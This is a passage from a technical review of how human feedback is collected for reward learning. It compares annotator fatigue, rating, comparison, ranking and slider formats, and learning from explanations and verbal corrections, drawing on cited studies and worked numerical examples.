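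Collecting more labels under the same conditions reduces random noise but doesn't remove this shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers still lack tools to distinguish labels that reflect a stable preference from those that don't.

### Remedies within a session

Session caps are the simplest remedy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave crowdworkers only 20 texts per coding task to reduce fatigue. Such caps are usually precautions and not based on a measured decline. In the Shahriari study, quality held up for about 75 clips, but a clip with a one-sentence description takes much less effort than a pair of essays.

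Very short sessions waste time on instructions and warm-up. In the falling-beta model, at 20 seconds per query, a 25-query session provides 1.3 bits per minute and a 50-query session provides 1.0. If each session also needs five minutes of instructions, both provide about 0.8.

A break doesn't require repeating the instructions. In the same model, a break halfway through 100 queries raises the total from 22.7 bits to 34.6 if the person recovers fully, or to 28.4 if they regain half of the beta they lost. The person could answer another 15 queries during a five-minute break, but adding those after the hundredth query would yield only 0.7 bits. Breaks are therefore worth trying even if people recover only partly. But the model assumes that rest restores consistency, which neither the Shahriari study nor the surveys that Hess and colleagues analysed tested. If the problem is boredom, a change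 of task might work better.

Another possibility is to change the input method partway through. Shahriari and colleagues suggest free text for early, exploratory feedback and structured corrections for longer periods of work. Their results make this reasonable, but each participant used only one method, so they didn't test switching between them.

Repeating items can reveal a decline in consistency even when no one knows the right answers. A program shows some pairs twice near the start of a session and other pairs twice near the end. If the chance that a person gives their usual answer falls from 90% to 75%, agreement between the two showings falls from 82% to about 63%. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 80 repeated pairs at each end of the session. That is far too many for one person, but a group of 20 would need only four per person at each end.

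Repeated questions measure only consistency, so someone who always picks the longer reply will pass. Swapping the left and right positions catches people who always click on the same side, and including a few pairs in which the longer reply is clearly worse catches people who judge by length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that drift over time. These checks use some of the person's limited attention, so they make more sense for large projects than for someone answering ten questions to personalise a chatbot.

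A more ambitious approach assigns each query to whoever is currently in the best state to answer it. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a recommender system that ranks annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. This led to fewer labelling errors than ignoring mood and fatigue, although the accuracy of the trained models improved less.

The annotators were simulated, however, and the simulation assumed that fatigue reduced their performance by 2% or 4%, so a system with data on their fatigue would be expected to do better. The tasks, such as identifying handwritten digits, also had known right answers. A real system would have to measure fatigue by asking annotators about it, which adds to their burden, or infer it from their response times, which also change with practice. Annotators paid per answer would have a reason to hide their tiredness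 if admitting it meant less work.

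## Ratings, comparisons and rankings compared

Some errors in feedback come from the format of the question, so they would remain even if nobody got tired. Someone who rates outputs has to keep the same standard throughout a session, and someone who ranks them has to keep several in mind at once. Studies have compared the formats, but the results often depend on what the researchers measured.

### Ratings

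A person rating a clip or a reply has to remember what a four out of five looks like and decide whether this one matches.

A program can treat a rating as a quantity. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaled ratings of chatbot replies from 1–7 to 0–1 and trained a reward model to predict them. This treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, although many people give a 7 far more reluctantly than a 4.

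White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use only the order of the ratings. Their reward model gives each clip a score R, which runs from 0 for the worst clip to 1 for the best. Boundaries divide this range into one class for each rating. If B₁ and B₂ are the boundaries of a class, the probability that the person gives that rating is proportional to

exp(−k × (R − B₁) × (R − B₂))

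where a larger k means more consistent ratings. With five equal classes and a k of 30, a clip that scores 0.7 is in the middle of the fourth class. It has a 62% chance of getting a four, a 19% chance each of getting a three or a five, and less than a 1% chance of getting anything lower.

The program sets the boundaries between ratings by counting how many clips the person gave each rating. If the person rated 20 of 100 clips bad, 50 acceptable and 30 good, the program sorts the clips from lowest to highest by its own scores and puts the boundaries after the 20th and the 70th. Strict and lenient people therefore get different boundaries. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines the two approaches by treating ratings as both classes and quantities.

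One set of boundaries between ratings can't fit someone who starts out lenient and becomes strict. Suppose a robot improves during training, but the person's standard rises with it, so they keep rating its clips three out of five. The reward model then can't learn from those ratings that the later behaviour is better. White and colleagues list inconsistent ratings as an open problem, especially as attention and energy decline. Showing a few early clips again late in the session would reveal the drift, as would asking the person to compare an early clip with a late one.

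People also differ from one another in how they rate the same reply. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, a fourth person's rating was on average 1.08 points away from the rounded average of three others. That is a large difference, given that about 80% of the replies scored above 4.

Adding levels to the rating scale helps only up to a point. One of the researchers on the White study rated clips of a simulated running robot on scales with two to eight levels. Scales with three to seven levels gave better results than those with two or eight, but the test used only one expert and three training runs per scale. In simulations without people, extra levels helped one robot and hurt another.

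### Pairwise comparisons

To compare two outputs, a person looks for the differences and decides which ones matter. Their standard can drift over the session without harm, as long as it stays the same while they judge each pair. The program fits the Bradley-Terry model to the answers.

*Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research, going back to Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, as evidence that people compare items more consistently than they rate them, and with less mental effort. In the paper's own analysis, a test of whether a classifier treats different groups of people equally needs twice as many comparisons as single labels to be equally reliable. Comparisons therefore save effort overall only if each takes less than half the effort of a label.

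A comparison doesn't show whether either option is good. White and colleagues point out that someone who sees two bad clips can only say which is better, so the answer doesn't show how far the system is from the person's goal.

Near-ties are a more common problem. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged 31% of the pairs equal. The researchers had to leave these pairs out when training a reward model because their version of the Bradley-Terry model requires a winner, so the effort of judging them was wasted.

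Cycles are harder to repair. Suppose three chatbot replies have these scores for three qualities, where 3 is best:

| Reply | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A person who picks whichever reply is better on more qualities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards fits these answers, because A would need a higher reward than itself. If the person judges each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when all three rewards are equal. It then predicts a 50% chance of either answer for every pair, although the person gives the same answer every time.

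Mistakes can also produce cycles. If someone has a clear order for three replies and judges each pair correctly 90% of the time, their three answers form a cycle 9% of the time, rising to 19% if their accuracy is 75%. One cycle is therefore weak evidence that a person's preferences are really circular, but the evidence is much stronger if the cycle keeps recurring when they judge the same pairs again.

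### Ratings tested against comparisons

White and colleagues asked 20 people who were new to the task to train one of three simulated robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order with a ten-minute break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

People gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. For the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many pairs looked very similar. People found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, although they liked the two formats equally. For the two robots with a measurable goal, ratings produced similar or better results than comparisons.

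The ratings had only two levels, good and bad, so the study compared approval and disapproval with comparisons. Its result agrees with the lunar-lander study by Koppol and colleagues, in which comparisons took more effort than a thumbs up or down, but it doesn't show how ordinary people would do with a five-point scale. The study also had only six or seven people per robot. The researchers report a clearer advantage for ratings among the three best participants, but this is weaker evidence because they selected those people by their results.

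Each rating took less time than a comparison because it involved only one clip. People got through fewer clips per minute when rating (14.0) than when comparing (17.4).

Bansal and colleagues separately collected ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot replies, then checked whether the higher-rated reply also won the comparison. Over 500 pairs judged by people, the two formats agreed 40.6% of the time.

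The researchers count the two formats as disagreeing on about 60% of pairs. In about 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the formats favoured opposite replies. Ties are common with ratings because replies that differ slightly often get the same whole number.

When both formats gave a winner, they agreed 66% of the time, close to the 68% agreement between repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The two studies used different people and replies, but the similar figures suggest that ordinary inconsistency could explain most of the reversals. The reversals and ties also tended to involve replies of similar quality.

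The format may still change what people look for. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, people rated denser replies higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In another, a dense reply won the comparison but got a low rating. Because these examples conflict, they don't show that people consistently favour a particular quality in either format.

The researchers also trained reward models on each format, using labels from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used them to pick the best of 64 replies from a small chatbot. They then measured how often the selected reply beat one from a reference model, with people as judges:

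| Training format | Gain in win rate, judged by comparisons | Gain in win rate, judged by ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good when people judge the results by comparing them, but the advantage disappears when they rate them instead. A researcher who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate that format's benefit. The experiment's language models are long out of date and the training used no human labels, so the results don't show which format is the better use of people's time.

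### Rankings

Programs usually fit rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. For three replies, and a beta of 1,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))]

If replies A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, the person picks A first 67% of the time and then picks B over C 73% of the time. The chance of getting the whole order right is therefore 49%. With two replies, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

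To find the best of eight clips shown one at a time, a person needs to remember only the best so far. To rank all eight, they have to remember every clip or watch some again. A ranking of eight also has 28 pairs to get right, compared with six in a ranking of four. Someone who remembers the best and worst clips but has forgotten the middle ones can still submit a complete ranking, and the program learning from it then treats the arbitrary order in the middle as evidence of their preferences. A partial ranking, in which people order only their top few choices, avoids some of this guessing.

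### Rankings, comparisons and sliders

Memory matters much less when people can see all the options at once. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared its own slider method, Active-C-MoSH, with full rankings, partial rankings and pairwise comparisons. Twenty-one people on Amazon Mechanical Turk tried all four methods to choose AI-generated photos for a magazine cover. Each task specified a balance between realism and vivid colour.

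With Active-C-MoSH, a person sets two bounds for each quality, a target they would like to reach and a limit they won't go beyond. The program shows some options, the person moves one bound, and the program shows new options that fit better. It treats each move as a ranking, with the options closest to the new bound at the top. It also searches just outside the bounds for better options the person may have missed.

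People rated each method from 1 to 5 for mental effort and for how well it let them express their preferences:

| Method | Mental effort | Expressiveness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active-C-MoSH | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Partial ranking | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 |

People reported the least effort for full ranking, perhaps because photos are quick to take in and place little demand on memory. Ranking long videos or essays could be much harder. The methods are in the same order in both columns, so people found the more expressive methods more tiring.

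After two rounds of feedback, Active-C-MoSH found significantly better photos than pairwise comparisons or full rankings, but its advantage over partial rankings wasn't statistically significant. The researchers scored photos with a formula based on targets and limits, which may favour a method that asks users for them. Each method also chose its options differently, so the study can't isolate the effect of the sliders.

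Chen and colleagues also measured how soon people stopped after a good photo appeared, which they take as a sign of confidence. Active-C-MoSH had no significant advantage at first. After four attempts with it, a separate group did better than people had done with the other methods, but the comparison is unfair because nobody got the same practice with those methods.

In a case study, an expert used the four methods to plan radiation treatment for three past cervical cancer patients. The expert had six goals, such as covering the tumour and sparing the bladder, and a time limit of 30 minutes. On a scale where 1 matches the doctor-approved plan, Active-C-MoSH averaged 1.11 and the other methods 0.80 to 0.82. For one patient, the expert found a plan with better tumour coverage and a lower bladder dose than the approved one. With pairwise comparisons, the expert struggled to improve on a plan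 with 89.0% coverage, compared with 95.6% in the approved plan.

The difference is large, but it comes from one person. Doctors who plan such treatments already think in terms of targets and dose limits, so sliders suit them unusually well, whereas someone who wants a kinder condolence letter has no such numbers to set.

### Comparing groups of clips

Comparing groups is another way to get more from each judgement. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a program that sorts clips of a robot into clusters of similar movements and displays them on a wheel. The person selects two groups, watches the clips, moves any that don't belong and picks the better group. They can also add single clips or follow the program's suggestions.

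If one group has five clips and the other has three, the program turns the judgement into five pairs for the reward model. When the researchers used all 15 possible pairs, the robot often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught the simulated Hopper robot to move to the right. They spent 21 minutes with each tool.

| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Groupwise comparison |
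|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs produced | – | 86.7% more |
| Wrong pairs | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The groupwise tool produced the better robot for seven of the ten people, but the study was too small to establish a statistically significant difference. People rated the groupwise tool more efficient and useful, but the pairwise tool easier to use. Seven of the ten disliked how little control they had with the pairwise tool, and several complained that it didn't let them explore the robot's behaviour. The person who trained the best robot did so with the groupwise tool, but found choosing between two clips less mentally demanding.

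The 86.7% increase is in the number of pairs, not the number of judgements. If each group judgement produced four pairs on average, people made fewer than half as many judgements with the groupwise tool. The pairs from one judgement also depend on each other, so one misjudged group can add several wrong pairs.

In simulations, Kompatscher and colleagues limited every method to the same number of pairs. Groups chosen by the program did worse than ordinary pairs, while groups chosen by a simulated person did slightly but not significantly better. Groupwise comparison therefore seems to help mainly by producing more pairs and letting people choose what to compare. But the simulated person chose groups using the clips' true rewards, which real people have to estimate by watching.

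The wheel works best with fewer than 200 clips, and the researchers doubt that it would suit the enormous range of replies a chatbot can give.

### Long answers

Most of the time spent judging long chatbot answers goes into reading. If a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds to read, comparing two answers takes two and a half minutes of reading. Ranking four answers takes five minutes of reading and gives a result for all six possible pairs. Comparing those pairs separately takes 15 minutes if the person reads both answers each time. Rating the four answers also takes five minutes of reading, and the ratings imply a result for each pair. But at the 41% rate of ties in the Bansal study, only three or four of the six pairs would have a winner.

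A program could instead make each comparison easier by breaking both answers into separate claims and lining up the ones that differ. This help is worth some extra time if it makes people more accurate. Suppose people need 155 seconds to read two answers and decide, and are right 75% of the time. If the program raised their accuracy to 80%, each comparison would yield 47% more information, so the help would be worthwhile if it added less than about 73 seconds. For clips that people compare in four seconds, the same improvement would justify adding less than two seconds. This calculation leaves out mental effort, which could rise even as accuracy improves.

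### What people prefer and what helps them

All these formats assume that people can recognise a good output. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 maths and trivia questions. For each question, language models wrote two step-by-step plans for finding the answer. The study's 126 participants picked the plan they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately. They then followed one of the two plans, chosen at random, using a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia.

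The researchers used people's speed and accuracy, adjusted for differences in skill, to work out which plan was more helpful. Most people preferred the more helpful plan for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These percentages may be a little too pessimistic. People followed each plan only about seven times on average, so the researchers must sometimes have misidentified the more helpful plan, which would push the result towards 50%. But a separate check, which pools thousands of attempts, supports the main finding. People were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

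People favoured shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. They also chose familiar methods. In a question about a basketball player's average number of three-pointers, most people preferred a plan that added up the points for all the games before dividing. Only 30% of those who followed it got the answer right on their first try, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan, which worked out the points per game first.

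Some faults appeared only when people used the plans. One trivia plan included a step to look up a film director's "biggest box office hit", which led five people to the wrong page. The other plan used the phrase "major films" instead, and everyone who followed it succeeded. In a sample of failed attempts, most errors came from people carrying out a correct step badly.

A slower comparison or a more detailed rating might not have revealed these problems, because people gave their opinion before trying either plan. Measuring how well a plan works takes more time, up to three minutes per attempt in this study, and requires a task with a checkable result. Balepur and colleagues suggest collecting these measurements for selected cases. For tasks without a checkable result, such as writing a condolence letter, the person's preference may be the best evidence available.

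### Where each format has done best

| Format | Conditions under which it has done best |
|---|---|
| Two-level ratings | Short clips, a fixed amount of time and many similar-looking pairs, in the study by White and colleagues |
| Pairwise comparisons | Chatbot replies that people later judged by comparing them, in the study by Bansal and colleagues |
| Rankings | Photos that people could take in quickly, where full rankings took the least effort and partial rankings came close to the sliders in quality, in the study by Chen and colleagues |
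| Groupwise comparisons | Trained users and a few dozen to 200 clips that fall into clear clusters, in the study by Kompatscher and colleagues |
| Sliders | Goals that people can express as targets and limits, in the study by Chen and colleagues |

A system can also use different formats at different stages. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, which quickly separate good behaviour from bad, and then switching to comparisons to distinguish clips with the same rating. The switch makes most sense once most clips earn the top rating, because further ratings then reveal little and people need to see two clips together to notice the small differences that remain. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* applies the framework of Jeon and colleagues to six kinds of feedback, which makes combinations of formats easier to design.

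## Learning a reward from explanations and verbal corrections

When someone picks one of two robot movements, the system learns which one they prefer but not why. They may have liked its speed, its distance from the stove, or both. The system can work out the reason from further comparisons or ask the person for it. Some researchers have asked people for a reason with each comparison. Others have dropped the comparison and let people say what the robot should change.

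### Which feature mattered

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people to pick the better of two simulated car drives and then say which feature was most responsible for their choice. The seven features included the car's speed and its distance from other cars.

The system treats the reason as another noisy choice. If w is the weight a person gives a feature and d is the difference between the two drives in that feature, then w × d is what the feature contributes to the gap in reward. People are more likely to name features that contribute more:

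P(feature f) = exp(β × |w_f × d_f|) / Σ exp(β × |w_i × d_i|)

If three features contribute 2, 1 and 0 units to the gap, and beta is 1, people name the first 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%. With seven features, the reason can add up to log2 7 = 2.8 bits to the one bit from the comparison, without the person having to watch anything more. People can also answer "I don't know", in which case the system learns from the comparison alone.

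In tests with simulated people, the system learned the reward faster with reasons than without them, even when the reasons were sometimes wrong. In a laboratory study, people preferred the driving that the system learned with reasons and reported a better experience training it.

Asking for a reason may also make the choice itself more reliable. In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated an average beta of 5.65 when they also asked for a reason and 1.6 when they didn't. On a pair where a beta of 1.6 gives 75% consistency, 5.65 gives 98%. Most participants also thought that naming a feature helped them compare. But when the system was going to ask for a reason, it picked drives that differed in only a few features. Such pairs are probably easier to judge anyway, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of easier pairs.

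### What people leave out

A reason also implies something about the features the person didn't mention. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its flavour, a listener will assume its weight mattered little. Linguists call this a pragmatic inference. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds it into preference learning.

Suppose a person picks a zesty, brown, heavy mushroom over a mild, white, light one and explains that they like zesty mushrooms. The program makes new pairs by swapping the two colours, the two weights or both, and assumes the person would still pick the zesty mushroom. If the person leaves out k features, the program can make 2^k − 1 new pairs, so an explanation that mentions one feature out of six gives it 31.

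The extra pairs express the inference in a form the reward model can learn from, but they add no new evidence. Across the original pair and all the swaps, the winning mushroom is brown as often as it is white, so these pairs don't teach the reward model to favour either colour.

The inference can go wrong when several unmentioned features add up. Suppose flavour is worth 2 units in the zesty mushroom's favour, and three unmentioned features are worth 1 unit each. Swapping all three makes the zesty mushroom worse by 1 unit, but the program still labels it better. Only one of the seven made-up pairs gets the wrong label, so the harm here is limited. A more serious problem is that people leave out what seems too obvious to say, such as that a mushroom shouldn't be poisonous. As a precaution, Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair. This assumes only that an unmentioned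 feature didn't matter to this choice, which is weaker than assuming it never matters.

The full method also asks about each feature separately, for example whether the person prefers the size of mushroom A or mushroom B. In simulations with six features, combining these questions with the swaps gave the most accurate rewards from a few examples, and ordinary comparisons gave the least accurate. The advantage was largest when only a few features mattered. The method also beat ordinary comparisons on flight bookings, where people had described their preferences in their own words and a language model picked out the features.

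The researchers then recruited 36 people, in three groups of 12, to answer 30 queries about mushrooms. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described the important features. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards. Compared with the first group, the second found it harder to describe their preferences, reported more frustration and took longer. The third group showed no significant increase on any of these measures.

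Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than answering a question about every feature. That may be true, but it is odd that only the second group found the task harder, because the third group did everything the second group did and also wrote descriptions. Each group had 12 different people, so chance differences between the groups could explain the result. The study was also too small to show that descriptions take no extra effort. Participants worked from tastiness formulas the researchers gave them, so they already knew exactly which features mattered. People with only a vague sense of why they prefer something would have to work that out first.

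### Which steps mattered

Features need names that people understand, and much of what a robot senses has no such name. So after people compare two clips, *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets them mark the steps in each that influenced their decision, instead of naming features.

To learn from the marks, the program first works out which steps the reward model itself relies on. It calculates how much the predicted reward would change if the numbers that describe each step changed slightly, and averages the result over 16 slightly altered copies of the clip. It then trains the reward model to minimise the sum of three penalties:

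total loss = preference loss + 0.25 × annotation loss + 0.23 × structural loss

The preference loss is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong choice. The annotation loss grows when the reward model relies on steps the person didn't mark or ignores steps they did. The structural loss favours reward models that rely on few steps, because people's explanations usually mention only a few things.

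Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots, with 700 comparisons per run and ten runs per condition. When the simulated person made no mistakes, average results were better with marked steps for all three robots, but the improvement was clear only for Hopper. With simulated mistakes of various kinds, marking steps significantly sped up learning in quite a few cases. Training eventually reached the same level with or without the marks.

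All the marks were simulated, using a technique that calculates which steps mattered to an already trained robot. The program examines its own reward model in a similar way. Real people may mark different steps. Someone who sees Hopper fall might mark the fall and miss the bad landing half a second earlier that caused it.

Marking steps could also be hard work, since each clip had up to 50 steps and a person would have to judge as many as 100 per query. Even marking the best part of a single landing was the hardest type of feedback in the experiment by Koppol and colleagues. Karalus acknowledges the added mental load but suggests that people would answer fewer queries and might feel less frustrated than when they can only choose between two clips.

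### Whether explanations repay the effort

If a comparison takes t seconds and an explanation adds e seconds, explaining saves time only if it cuts the number of queries by more than e / (t + e). For two short clips that people compare in four seconds, a ten-second explanation has to eliminate more than 71% of the queries. For two long chatbot answers that take 155 seconds to read and judge, the same explanation has to eliminate only about 6%. Explanations are therefore most useful when people have already spent a long time watching or reading.

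In *Explainable Active Learning for Preference Elicitation*, Cantürk and Aydoğan (2023) asked people how exhausting explanations were. Their system recommends recipes to new users. First, 98 Turkish volunteers marked either 15 or 30 recipes as liked or disliked. The system then showed them five more recipes, one at a time, each with a prediction of whether they would like it and an explanation. The explanation sorted the recipe's ingredients, cooking time, cuisine and nutrition levels into those that counted for the recipe, those that counted against it and those that made no difference, and the volunteers corrected the sorting.

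The system learns from these corrections by adding made-up, single-ingredient recipes to its training data. If someone says that tomato makes a recipe better and onion makes it worse, the system adds a liked recipe containing only tomato and a disliked recipe containing only onion. If they say that pepper makes no difference, it ignores pepper from then on.

After excluding seven people whose answers were inconsistent, the researchers put the burden ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

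| How exhausting was it to... | People who marked 15 recipes | People who marked 30 recipes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mark the recipes as liked or disliked | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Go through the five explanations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Sort features into plus, minus and no difference | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Correcting five explanations was about as exhausting as marking 30 recipes, so correcting one explanation was roughly as tiring as marking six recipes. People didn't mind much, since all the exhaustion ratings were below the middle of the scale. They also found the explanations clear, rating them 0.72 out of 1.

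Everyone in the study corrected explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the corrections helped. To measure this, Cantürk and Aydoğan used simulated users with known tastes. They scored the system's predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. After five recipes, the best version of the system scored 0.403 with corrections and 0.331 without them.

The system could also have closed this gap of 0.072 by asking for more likes and dislikes. Without corrections, its score rose by about 0.0043 per recipe at the start and by an average of 0.0012 over the next 225 recipes. At those rates, closing the gap would have taken between 17 and 60 more answers. Correcting five explanations was about as tiring as giving 30 simple answers, so the two approaches take roughly the same effort for the same improvement. However, this estimate measures effort in real people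 and improvement with simulated users, who never made mistakes about their own tastes. It also ignores preferences that depend on combinations. The researchers point out that someone can like pizza and pineapple but dislike them together.

More recent work lets people explain choices in free text. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a person can add a reason such as "because it avoids collisions" to any comparison, and a language model converts it into numbers that help train the reward model. The reason is optional, so people don't have to invent one.

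*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why methods that learn from explanations need to be compared with a strong baseline. Three people judged robot behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. Adding reasons to ordinary preference learning raised how often they preferred the result from 33% to 65% at one setting and from 23% to 67% at another. But preference learning with regularization, which generally means a penalty that stops a model from fitting its data too closely, reached 68% and 82% without reasons, and using both gave 67% and 80%. There is no point in asking people for explanations if a change to the training formula works as well.

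The same doubt applies to Karalus's results. The baseline didn't include the structural loss, which requires nothing from the person, so some of the improvement may have come from that loss rather than from the marked steps.

Explanations from the system can also reduce effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, 12 people reported a significantly lower workload when the robot's comparison queries came with an explanation, but they didn't rank the versions with explanations significantly higher. Their comments suggest that the explanations helped them focus, but sometimes got in the way when they wanted to balance several goals. *Robots That Know What to Ask* varied how much guidance people received and how specific it was, and found only a trend towards lower workload in one condition. The task was easy and had no time pressure, which left little room to reduce the workload.

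### From a sentence to a better movement

Instead of comparing trajectories, a person can say what the robot should do differently. Hirota and colleagues (2025) developed a method that learns a reward from such comments. The person watches one trajectory and responds with a sentence such as "move farther from the stove". *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version, to which Hirota and colleagues added a way to choose which trajectories to show.

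The system first has to connect sentences with movements. It converts each of them into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it at a point in an abstract space. One neural network converts trajectories, and a language model called T5 converts sentences. The training data consists of pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. Training adjusts both networks so that the step from A to B points in the same direction as the sentence. If φ(A) and φ(B) are the embeddings of the trajectories and ψ is the embedding of the sentence, the probability that the sentence fits the pair is

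P(sentence fits) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A))))

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, for speed and distance from the stove, and "move farther from the stove" is (0, 1). If A is at (0.5, 0.1) and B is at (0.5, 0.6), the step from A to B is (0, 0.5), the product is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. If the robot had moved closer to the stove by the same amount, the probability would be 38%. Real embeddings have many more numbers, and none has such a clear meaning.

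These sentences describe how B differs from A without saying which one a person prefers. "Move faster" is correct whenever B is faster than A, even if the eventual user wants a slower robot. The system can therefore learn the words' meanings once and use them to learn many people's preferences.

With two simulated robots, the direction of the step between two trajectories matched the description in 85% and 83% of new examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Training only the trajectory network and leaving the language model unchanged reduced accuracy to 76% and 73%.

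The simplest use of the embeddings is to improve one movement at a time. After each comment, the system searches a stored set of trajectories for the one that best fits the requested change. In simulations, the movements got better but never reached the best possible one. The system responds only to the latest comment, so it can alternate between two good movements, each of which fixes a fault in the other.

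### What one comment reveals

To avoid going in circles, the system can learn a reward from all the comments so far. It does this by imagining an improved trajectory. If the robot's movement is at φ and the comment is ψ, the improved version is at

φ + ψ

In the example, adding the comment (0, 1) to a movement at (0.5, 0.1) gives an imagined movement at (0.5, 1.1), which has the same speed but is much farther from the stove. The robot may not be able to perform this movement, but the system only needs a point that the reward model can score.

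The person has in effect said that the imagined movement would be better than the real one. The system treats this as a pairwise comparison in which the person preferred the imagined movement, and fits the Bradley-Terry model to it. Hirota and colleagues call the resulting penalty the explicit loss.

The person could also have asked for something else. Because they mentioned the stove and not the speed, the system infers that moving farther away would improve things more than moving faster. It takes a sample of other sentences, imagines the movement that each would have produced, and treats each of these as the loser of a comparison with the movement the person asked for. The average penalty over these comparisons is the implicit loss. The reward model minimises

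loss = explicit loss + δ × implicit loss

where δ sets how much the second part counts.

Suppose the reward model currently gives 1 unit of reward for each unit of distance and 0.5 for each unit of speed. It scores the imagined movement farther from the stove 1 unit above the real one, so in the explicit comparison it gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the imagined movement. "Move faster" would have produced a movement that scores 0.5 units above the real one. That is 0.5 units below the movement farther from the stove, so the model gives a 62% chance that the person prefers the farther one to the faster one. Training raises both probabilities. The explicit loss trains the model to reward distance, and the implicit loss trains it to reward distance more than speed.

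This resembles the pragmatic inference that Peng and colleagues use, but it makes a weaker assumption. The system infers that unmentioned changes would help less than the one the person asked for, while Peng's method treats unmentioned features as irrelevant to the choice. Even the weaker assumption can fail, because people may mention the first fault they notice instead of the worst one. If a robot passes too close to a pan and then fumbles with a spoon, someone who starts typing immediately may mention only the pan, even if the fumble was worse.

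In simulations, combining the two losses worked better than using either alone, and the system learned faster from comments than from comparisons. The simulated people chose their comments from the sentences the researchers had prepared for the system, so the simulations did not test how the system handles unfamiliar wording.

The 2025 version also uses the information gain described earlier to choose which trajectory to show. To predict what people will say, it assumes that they are more likely to make comments that point more directly from the trajectory they saw to their ideal one. In simulations, it learned faster with trajectories chosen this way than with random ones.

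### Three studies with a kitchen robot

Hirota and colleagues tested the method on a simple task in which a real robot arm had to pick up a spoon hanging on a wall above a stove without passing over the pan on the stove. They ran three studies with ten people in each, and the same ten people took part in the first two.

In the first study, people commented on a robot's movements, starting with a poor one, until they were satisfied or had completed ten rounds. They liked the experience and thought the robot adapted quickly. Some were satisfied early, while others needed many rounds, perhaps because the system could choose from only 32 stored movements and none was what they wanted.

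The second study compared comments with pairwise comparisons. Each person answered 20 queries of each kind. Half the participants started with comments and half with comparisons. After every five queries, they rated the movement that the system currently ranked highest.

| Measure | Comments | Comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time per query | 11.3% less | – |
| Average survey score | 23.9% higher | – |
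| People who called it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| People who called it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| People who called it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

People rated the learned movements significantly higher over the session with comments than with comparisons. Their ratings dipped between the fifth and tenth comments, which may be chance in such a small group.

Comments took less time even though people had to type them, because they watched one movement instead of two and didn't have to choose between nearly equal options. The saving was modest, with a person able to make 22 or 23 comments in the time it takes to answer 20 comparisons. Times also varied more for comments because some people wrote long sentences. The researchers expect that speaking instead of typing would save more time.

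The third study, with ten people in total, compared trajectories chosen by information gain with random ones. Average survey scores were 8.3% higher for the chosen trajectories, but people's ratings of the learned movements did not differ significantly. The researchers point out that both methods drew 20 trajectories from the same set of 32, so their selections overlapped heavily. The study therefore provides little evidence about how active querying would perform with a larger choice of trajectories.

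### How far the results go

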